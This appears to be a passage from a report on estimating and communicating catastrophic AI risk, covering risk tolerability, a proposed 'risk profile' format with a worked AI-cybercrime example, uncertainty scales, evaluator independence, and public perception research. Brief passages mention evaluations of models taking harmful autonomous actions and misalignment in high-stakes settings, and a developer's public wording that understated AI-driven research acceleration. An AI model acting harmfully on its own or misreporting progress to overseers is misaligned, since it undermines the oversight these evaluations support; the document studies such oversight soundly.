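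The developers' own frameworks have a similar structure. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum acceptable probability for it. Google DeepMind's framework also uses capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels".

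Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues object that developers choose different baselines, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. Using the models already available as the baseline can also hide growth in the total risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by a tenth, every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, even though the total risk has become 2.6 times as high.

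### Is 10% over five years intolerable?

In the Delphi study, experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that under many risk-governance frameworks this would be "intolerable" and require action. MIT Sloan describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

This is plainly right if the catastrophe is a million deaths. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people. The Delphi figure is about a hundred times that limit, for an event with 20,000 times as many deaths.

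The choice of limit matters, though. The British nuclear limits concern the risk to one person, so they ignore how many people would die together. A 10% chance over five years of an event that kills a million people, spread evenly over the world's population, would give each person about a 1 in 410,000 chance of dying per year. That is not far above the level that counts as broadly acceptable. Limits for individuals were designed for people who live near a plant, and they are badly suited to a danger shared by eight billion people.

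The claim is much weaker if the catastrophe is a loss of $100 billion, which also meets the study's threshold. Hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian each did more than $100 billion of damage in the United States between 2005 and 2022, so Americans already live with a higher risk of such losses than 10% every five years. They spend money to reduce that risk, but many still live on the coast. Since the study didn't measure the risks of deaths and financial losses separately, nobody can tell how much of each 10% comes from losses of this kind.

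Two of the risks in the study, "power centralization" and "competitive dynamics", also have no single operator to hold to the limit, whereas a nuclear regulator can close a plant that fails its test. Calling these risks intolerable gives governments a reason to act, but it doesn't identify what they should forbid.

Finally, the 10% is an average of experts' opinions, and the LEAP panel's figures for larger disasters are far lower. Its median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Even that implies that an average person has at least a 1 in 15,000 chance of dying this way each year, which is close to the nuclear industry's upper limit. Someone who trusts LEAP more than the Delphi study could reject the 10% and still conclude that British safety rules would require developers to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

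### Where benefits enter

A model's benefits don't change how likely or how bad a disaster would be, so they belong in the decision about whether the risk is worth taking, not in either estimate. Suppose an AI system for diagnosing disease would save 2,000 lives a year and has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so on average the system saves far more people than it kills. If the disaster would kill a million people instead, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year and the system isn't worth having.

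Averages don't show who gains and who loses. A patient who takes a risky drug accepts the danger in return for a chance of getting better, but most victims of an AI disaster might never have used the system. This is one reason to set fixed upper limits on risk. British regulators treat a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. They weigh costs against benefits only for risks below the limit.

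The comparison also needs a realistic alternative. If an older system with almost no risk of disaster already saves 1,900 of those 2,000 lives, the new one saves only 100 more. That is no more than the 100 deaths it is expected to cause, even in the milder version of the disaster.

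## Writing a shared risk profile

The hospital group's board now knows which harm it fears, how likely that harm is, how severe it would be and which defences are worth buying, but nobody outside the board's meetings can check any of this. A risk profile is a published record that gives the rating and the reasons for it in a fixed format, so that people who disagree with the board can point to the parts they dispute.

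### What a profile contains

Two opponents can use the same profile only if it settles the points on which people usually misunderstand each other. That takes eleven fields:

| Field | What the assessor writes |
|---|---|
| Definition | The outcome, its threshold, the place, and what counts as caused by AI |
| Horizon | The first and last dates that the estimate covers |
| Scenario | What the estimate assumes about AI progress, laws and safeguards |
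| Severity | How bad the harm would be in each area, with a separate rating for each |
| Likelihood | A range, and the method that produced it |
| Evidence | The records, tests, models and forecasts, and how good each one is |
| Disagreements | Who disputes the rating, what they would put instead, and why |
| Exposure | Who would suffer the harm |
| Action | Who could reduce the risk, and how |
| Date | When the assessor finished, and the version number |
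| Triggers | Findings that would raise or lower the rating |

Writing down the triggers in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away new evidence. If a sceptic agrees in January that ten shutdowns among the 200 hospital groups would justify a higher rating, they can't easily say in December that ten is too few.

An assessor who hasn't examined an area of harm should write "not assessed", because many readers will take a blank for a zero.

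The field for action should record only who can act. In the Delphi study, MIT asked experts who was responsible for each risk, and defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. The experts mostly named the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is useful, but opponents will find it easier to share a profile that leaves out obligation. They can agree that a bank could delay suspicious transfers even if they disagree about whether the law should require it to.

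### Agreeing on the fields and not on the numbers

A shared risk profile works much like the joint statement that a judge in an English civil court can order from opposing expert witnesses. The experts meet and write down what they agree on, what they dispute and why, and neither has to give up an opinion. Similarly, if one assessor puts a risk at 1% and another at 20%, the profile lists both figures under the same definition, time horizon and scenario.

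Filling in the fields can also show that two ratings don't conflict. In an October 2025 trial risk report for Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models taking harmful actions by themselves that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Less than a year later, Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the company's internal review of that report, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. The first rating covers the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025, while Hubinger's covers any AI built in the next ten years, so a person could believe both.

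Numbers make disagreements easier to locate. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may never find out that one means 2% and the other 40%. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact figures in their cybercrime estimates for decisions, but they published the detailed estimates partly so that other experts could "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

The choice of fields can bias the profile, though. A form that lists only harms could make every AI product look bad, and a company might reasonably refuse to fill it in. The best remedy is probably a separate record of benefits that decision-makers read alongside the profile. People may also disagree about how to define an outcome. The profile can then list two outcomes, each with its own estimate, but it can't be shared if everyone insists on their own definition.

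### What existing forms include and omit

*AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) proposed an early standard form for describing the risks of an AI system. Sherman and Eisenberg wanted engineers, company buyers and regulators to be able to use risk as a common language. The form describes one system and lists nine categories of risk, from privacy and security to "long-term and existential risk". A table marks whether each category applies to the system and whether the developer has done anything about it. Other sections cover test results and compliance with laws and standards. Sherman and Eisenberg filled in the form for five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, using only public information.

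They left out scores because there was little data on actual harm, so any score would mostly have reflected the biases of whoever wrote the profile. They admitted that a yes-or-no table gives equal weight to remote and everyday dangers. An AI that might one day learn to acquire resources gets the same mark as one that already puts racial stereotypes into hiring decisions. The table could still help a company choose between two products, but it would not help a legislator decide which danger to tackle first.

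The industry did not settle on a common form. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing risk in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary. Anthropic has gone further by publishing regular risk reports. Its August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and rates four kinds of threat in words such as "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that it gives both the total risk and the risk that Anthropic's models add, but leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, so it has no rating for AI-assisted cybercrime.

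*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. A fixed list of fields would at least make it clear which questions a company had left out.

International reports cover many companies at once. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, had more than 100 expert contributors and advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It is good at distinguishing whether a harm exists from how extensive it is. For instance, it describes AI-enabled scams and blackmail as well documented, but says that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. That sentence could go directly into a profile's evidence field. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright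 and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, and it makes no policy recommendations.

The UN General Assembly set up a broader scientific panel in 2025, with 40 members from every region. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers benefits as well as risks, including effects on human rights, jobs and children. The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but the report presents "a broad consensus among its members". No member has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell who would reject which finding.

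According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the panel's central difficulty is that governments trust bodies that represent them and respond to their priorities, but scientific credibility requires the freedom to tell governments things they would rather not hear. Profiles could ease this conflict a little, because a member who disagrees could enter a different figure instead of arguing for a vaguer sentence.

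Agreement between the two international reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel.

National risk registers come closest to a profile with numbers. Each entry in Britain's National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version of an event that the government considers plausible. For a cyberattack on the health and social care system, for example, the government rates the scenario's likelihood and impact, and lists its assumptions and what response and recovery would require.

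The rating applies only to that worst case, so smaller attacks can be far more likely. The government estimates the likelihood of deliberate attacks over two years, but of accidents and natural hazards over five. If a cyberattack has a 5% chance over two years and the risk stays constant, its chance over five years is about 12%. Someone who sees it on the same chart as a flood with a 5% chance over five years would wrongly think the two were equally likely. The evidence behind the register is partly classified. The government assesses slow-building problems, including some from AI, in a separate document.

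| Form | What it rates | How it expresses likelihood | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman and Eisenberg | One AI system | A risk applies or doesn't | Horizon, probability and size of harm |
| International AI Safety Report | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Mostly words, with some outside forecasts | Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm |
| UN panel's preliminary report | Benefits and risks of AI | Words such as "may" | Which members dispute which finding |
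| Britain's National Risk Register | One worst case per risk | Five numerical bands | Smaller versions of each event, slow-building risks |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | Four threats from its own models | Words such as "low" | Cyberattacks as a core threat |

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Two estimates can give the same likelihood but deserve very different levels of confidence. An ordinary coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a great many past tosses support that figure. Someone betting on a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed might also say 50%, for lack of any reason to favour either side. If each coin then lands heads in nine of ten tosses, that person should raise the estimate for the bent coin a lot but hardly change the one for the ordinary coin.

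The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, therefore uses two scales. Its likelihood scale attaches a range of probabilities to each of several terms, including these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
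| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, which are not tied to probabilities. IPCC authors choose a level by considering how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much it agrees (low, medium or high). They normally use the likelihood terms only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence. For other findings, they report only the confidence level.

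Under that rule, nobody would publish a likelihood for human extinction from AI, a result Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome. But a government that sees only "low confidence" can't know whether the experts lean towards 0.01% or 10%, and the cheapest policy can depend on which it is. An AI profile should therefore give a likelihood and a confidence level, even when confidence is low.

The IPCC's terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. The LEAP experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%, and the 2022 superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Both would be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, although the first is 30 times the second. Using numbers avoids this problem and the trouble readers have with probability words.

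AI reports mostly use ordinary language for both. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that by 2030 progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, without saying how likely each is. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could describe an unlikely event or a likely one about which the panel knows little.

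Anthropic's August report still rated the dangers of automated AI research "low", but with less confidence than before. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the drop in confidence to the company's best tests, which had become too easy for the models. A reader who compares only the headline ratings sees no change. A second scale for confidence would have shown a drop of one level while the likelihood stayed the same.

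METR has come closer to separating the two. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR added that its overall conclusion was highly uncertain and that it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This caveat matters because the interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, and other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

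### A profile for large-scale AI-assisted cybercrime

The definition is the hardest field to fill in for cybercrime. Because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, the profile below measures all cybercrime and records AI's contribution separately. It also includes a single enormous attack as a second outcome.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Outcome A: victims report at least $50 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI for one year. Outcome B: a single cyberattack that would have failed without AI does at least $100 billion of damage anywhere in the world. Neither threshold adjusts for inflation. |
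| Horizon | A: calendar year 2031. B: from 5 December 2026 to the end of 2030. |
| Scenario | A: slow progress, with AI as a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans by then. B: none specified. Gap: no estimate for a world with stronger laws or defences. |
| Severity | Money: A is 2.4 times the 2025 losses. Infrastructure: one attack can stop hospitals functioning, level 3 on the Delphi scale. Privacy: one attack can expose more than a million people, level 4. Rights and democratic norms: not assessed. Gap: no count of deaths. |
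| Likelihood | A: about 40% with slow progress and 80% with rapid progress, from expert forecasts and an assumed spread. B: between 0% and 15%, from a limit implied by expert forecasts. |
| Confidence | A: medium. B: low. |
| AI's contribution | Experts expect 2031 losses to be $24 billion higher with rapid progress than with slow. The FBI labelled about $893 million of 2025 losses as AI-enabled. Gap: no estimate for a world without AI. |
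| Evidence | FBI records: good for trends, but they cover only reported crime. LEAP forecasts: a large panel with no record yet at this range. Murray and colleagues: AI raised expected losses in seven of nine scenarios, but mostly according to simulated experts. |
| Disagreements | Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Whether the flood of newly found software flaws leads to more attacks. How much crime to attribute to AI. |
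| Exposure | MIT's experts rated finance and insurance highly vulnerable to fraud, and health care to loss of privacy. Gap: comparable loss figures for other countries. |
| Action | AI developers can block criminal users, software makers can fix flaws, banks can delay suspicious transfers, and police can pursue gangs. Gap: how much each measure would save. |
| Date | 5 December 2026, version 1. |
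| Triggers | Raise A if losses for 2026 exceed $30 billion, and lower it if they are below $21 billion. Raise B if one AI-enabled attack costs more than $10 billion. |

The likelihoods for outcome A start from the LEAP experts' median forecasts for 2031, which were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Calculating the chance of passing $50 billion also requires a spread around each median. The profile assumes that a typical expert is 90% sure the total will be between half and double the forecast, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With a narrower range, from two-thirds of the forecast to one and a half times it, the chances would be 37% with slow progress and 91% with rapid progress. The choice between slow and rapid progress affects the result much more than the choice of spread.

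Losses would have to grow by about 16% a year from 2025 to reach $50 billion in 2031. They grew by 26% in 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, well above even the rapid-progress forecast. One year's growth is a weak basis for a six-year projection, but it suggests that 40% could be too low.

The 15% upper limit for outcome B comes from the LEAP experts' forecasts for any AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Outcome B has a stricter threshold, so its probability can't be higher than 15% and may be much lower. The Delphi study's 21% for "weapons and cyberattacks" can't be used here because it combines cyberattacks with biological and other weapons.

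The rating also depends on the area it covers. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from cybercrime, more than ten times what the FBI recorded. A newspaper that applied outcome A's $50 billion threshold to the whole world would be describing something that has already happened.

### Keeping a profile up to date

The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows to about three to eight times as long in a year. An annual report on such systems is therefore partly out of date for most of the time before the next one appears. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs on particular topics, and IPS (2026) reports that the panel's first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027.

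A profile needs a fixed review date and triggers that bring the date forward. For cybercrime, the natural date is when the FBI publishes its annual figures. For an AI model, an assessor might review the profile whenever the developer releases a stronger version, gives it new tools or discovers that a safeguard has failed.

Each new version should explain whether the world, the evidence or the assessor's method changed. Anthropic's August report gives an example of new evidence about an old danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company discovered a gap in its protection against biological weapons that had lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic revised its earlier rating as a result. The danger had been higher than the company thought for eleven months and hadn't suddenly grown in August, so a chart that showed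 only the latest ratings would mislead people about when the problem arose.

Old versions should remain available for the same reason. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. METR kept both reviews online, each with an appendix on how they differ, so readers can see what changes the criticism led to.

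### Conflicts of interest and hidden evidence

Developers know the most about their own models, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavorable rating. Sherman and Eisenberg noticed this problem in 2023. An outsider is less likely to leave out embarrassing facts, but may not know about the most important tests. A sensible compromise is for the developer to supply the evidence and someone else to write the rating, with the profile stating who paid, who saw what and who could change the text.

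Outside reviews described as "independent" are done under different terms. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, but the three reviewers saw only the internal report, not the data behind it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it points out all important redactions that remain. All these reviews disclose their terms, so readers can decide how much to trust them.

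METR had much better access for its next assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, read internal data and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mainly to analyse data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

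The understatement was partly a matter of wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true of that figure, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

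METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could have seen that possibility in a profile that printed the estimate with its range. The profile would also have had to define what the factor measures. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would then account for a factor of about 1.8, so whether a threshold of 2 has been reached would depend on whether the factor measures all of the acceleration or only AI's share.

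Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger being assessed. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular deletion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

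Cotra, who works with METR, had argued six weeks earlier that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in AI could join the debate, and the public could learn which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra accepts that some information must stay secret, but wants evaluators to publish enough that readers have to trust only their honesty, not their judgement on every difficult question.

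When evidence has to stay secret, the profile should describe what is missing and how much the rating depends on it. METR did part of this with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An evaluator could also publish two estimates, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on all the evidence. In METR's case, the published benchmark analysis gives 1.9 and the overall judgement is about 2, so the hidden evidence seems to have affected METR's confidence more than its number. If the two estimates had been 1.2 and 2, readers would have had much more reason to demand that a second evaluator, or a government, examine the hidden evidence.

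## Using risk profiles in public debate

Most people will learn about a risk profile only from a sentence in the news, which may reduce it to a word such as "unlikely" or a single percentage. Psychologists have tested how people interpret such sentences, mostly with climate reports and official statistics.

### How people interpret "likely"

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the IPCC meant, with a lowest and a highest value. Among the 65 who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that fell within the IPCC's definition of above 90%. For "very unlikely", which means below 10%, half gave a range entirely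 above 10%. Another 67 volunteers could look up the definitions at any time, but only 6% of them got "very likely" right.

Several sentences contained double negatives, which might have confused people. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives are probably not the main explanation.

The problem extends beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

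Readers understand probability words better when the numbers are printed beside them. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found that this raised average agreement with the IPCC's definitions from 27% to 40%. The comparison group had a link to a table of definitions but clicked on it only one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. Agreement with the official ranges averaged 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made little difference. The 66% can't be compared directly with the 40%, because the two studies measured agreement differently. The IPCC's ranges are also harder to interpret because they overlap. Its "likely" runs from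 66% to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely".

Other organisations define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO.

None of these experiments tested probabilities as low as those in many AI forecasts, where the error could be much larger. If an assessor writes "very unlikely" to mean 0.3% and a reader takes it to mean 20%, the reader overestimates the risk 67-fold. A news story about a profile should therefore print the number next to the word instead of in a table at the end.

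### Whether a range costs trust

Assessors may leave out the range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how admitting uncertainty affects trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

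Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and barely changed trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. People's existing opinions, for instance about immigration, affected how much they trusted a number but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

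The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Each reader saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the 3.9% unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. However, these readers already trusted the statisticians, while few people on either side of the AI debate would say they trust their opponents.

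Estimates of AI risk are forecasts, unlike unemployment figures, which describe the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested whether this difference matters by showing 2,309 people in Britain either current or projected COVID-19 deaths. Giving a range had little effect on trust in either case. But they cite another study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. An average can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

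The ranges in these experiments were also narrow by the standards of AI risk. In a 12-country experiment by Kerr and colleagues, the top of the range was about three times the bottom. If a profile puts a risk between 0.01% and 10%, the top is a thousand times the bottom, and readers may well conclude that the assessor knows very little. They would be right, and their loss of trust in the number would show that the profile had informed them. The experiments give assessors a good reason to replace "nobody really knows" with a range, but they don't show that the range will make anyone believe the estimate.

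### What the public expects, and what it fears

The public can rate AI risks lower than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 35%, compared with 62% for experts. Part of the gap may come from the low threshold. Specialists who study power grids and hospital software can imagine many ways that AI could cause 50 deaths, which most people have had no reason to think about.

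The public also seems more concerned about harms that already exist than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 4,800 Americans in June 2024. On average, respondents rated present harms such as bias and misinformation as considerably more likely than catastrophic ones, and about as serious if they happened.

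A forecast doesn't measure how much someone fears a disaster, so a person who gives it a 35% chance may want stricter rules than one who gives it 70%. Research by the psychologist Paul Slovic helps explain why. In the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while a group of 15 risk specialists ranked it 20th. Yet when the League's members estimated how many people each activity killed in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure.

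The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year, while other people also considered the kind of danger. Slovic found that two groups of qualities explained much of the difference. The first, which he called dread, covers dangers that people can't control, did not choose, consider unfairly distributed, or expect to kill many at once. The second covers dangers that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects, or poorly understood by science.

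AI plausibly has most of these qualities, and the MIT Delphi study provides evidence for one of them. Its experts mostly rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave the people affected by AI at most moderate responsibility for preventing the harm. A person can understand the probabilities and still object when the people who create a danger are not the ones most exposed to it.

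The public can still be wrong about risks. The League's members in Slovic's work also expected a nuclear disaster to kill a great many people, a factual belief that evidence could correct. A risk profile helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If a worried citizen accepts the profile's likelihood and severity ratings and still wants the technology banned, more statistics will not change that person's mind.

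### What experts estimate and what citizens decide

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures. The first would prevent 100 deaths a year from errors by medical AI. The second would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points, which also saves 100 lives a year on average. Experts can estimate these numbers, but they have no special authority over whether a society should prefer the near-certain benefit or the lower chance of disaster.

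The hospital group's profile gives the theft of two million patients' records a higher severity level than five deaths, because each kind of harm is rated on its own scale. A security specialist can estimate how likely each harm is. But the patients have at least as much right as the specialist to say how much privacy they would give up to prevent one death, since the records and the lives are theirs. Citizens and their representatives should also decide how much risk to accept, and in return for what.

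Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' disputes about which groups are vulnerable were mostly about facts, so better evidence could settle them, while disputes about responsibility were mostly about values. One such question is whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what its customers' AI agents do. The answer depends on how far along a chain of causes blame should extend, and a survey of experts can't measure that.

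The division between experts judging facts and citizens judging values isn't exact. When the researchers set the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion, they made a value judgement before any expert had answered. Citizens can also know facts that experts lack, such as how often staff on a hospital ward ignore a warning from an AI system. But a public meeting will usually go better if the chair asks, for each dispute, whether evidence could settle it.

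### Asking the public directly

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) was an early attempt to ask citizens about their priorities. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the national population, voted on pairs of statements about what mattered most to them in making AI safe. The organisers wrote some of the statements, and participants added others. Software then ranked all 136 statements by how often they won.

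The winning statement was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, and should not rely on something they don't understand. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. The statement in last place was a proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild". As a group, statements about oversight and governance ranked above statements about any specific risk.

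These results suggest that citizens and experts may be judging different things. The Delphi experts ranked overreliance on AI 20th of 24 risks for severity, yet it was part of the public's top priority. One participant compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and worried that AI would weaken independent thinking. A severity scale based mainly on deaths and financial losses captures little of this kind of harm.

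The organisers of the exercise removed statements they could not act on, including one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". That made sense for a project meant to produce tests for language models, but it means the results can't show how many people would rather not have the technology. The statements also mentioned no probabilities or costs, so participants couldn't say how much risk they would accept.

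OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant meeting some of the participants and responding to the findings. Six participants attended the meeting. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies build tests for overreliance, monitor their models' effects after release and create regular forums for the public, but OpenAI's commitment did not oblige it to do any of this.

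A second exercise, later in 2023, had a more visible result. The same organisation and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the outcome. In 2024 the company added a principle about disability rights from this work to the rules for its commercial Claude models. The change was small and concerned how a chatbot should behave rather than how much danger the public would tolerate.

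An assembly could use a risk profile to get closer to answering that question. Its members could take the profile's ratings of likelihood and severity as given, hear from people who dispute them, and decide which risks they would pay to reduce. Members might still reject the profile's choice of harms, and the organisers would need to let them.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

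Many critics of p(doom) say it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An essay in Undark argues that AI companies have a motive to point to a hypothetical threat, because they sacrifice far less that way than by dealing with more immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

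The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. One result, from the second experiment, supported the critics. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so any such effect is probably small.

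The critics can reply that this study tests the wrong kind of distraction. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could give high ratings to all of them. But a legislature has a limited number of hearings, and a research funder has a fixed budget. If a committee spends its only session of the year on superintelligence, it won't discuss biased hiring software that year, even if its members are still concerned about it. Reading five headlines in a few minutes is also very different from seeing years of news coverage.

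This is a good reply, but it needs its own evidence. Researchers could compare the shares of hearings, grants and new laws devoted to present and future harms before and after extinction became a major news story. They would also have to check whether the total grew, because a committee that first meets to discuss extinction may later discuss fraud. For now, it is fair to say that news about extinction doesn't make people care much less about present harms, and that its effect on budgets is unknown.

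### How much evidence there is that profiles help

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a shared risk profile improves public debate. The case for profiles relies on studies of their parts, which found that putting numbers beside words reduces misunderstanding and that giving ranges reduces trust only slightly, at least when the ranges are narrow. Neither result shows that opponents who share a profile will argue more productively.

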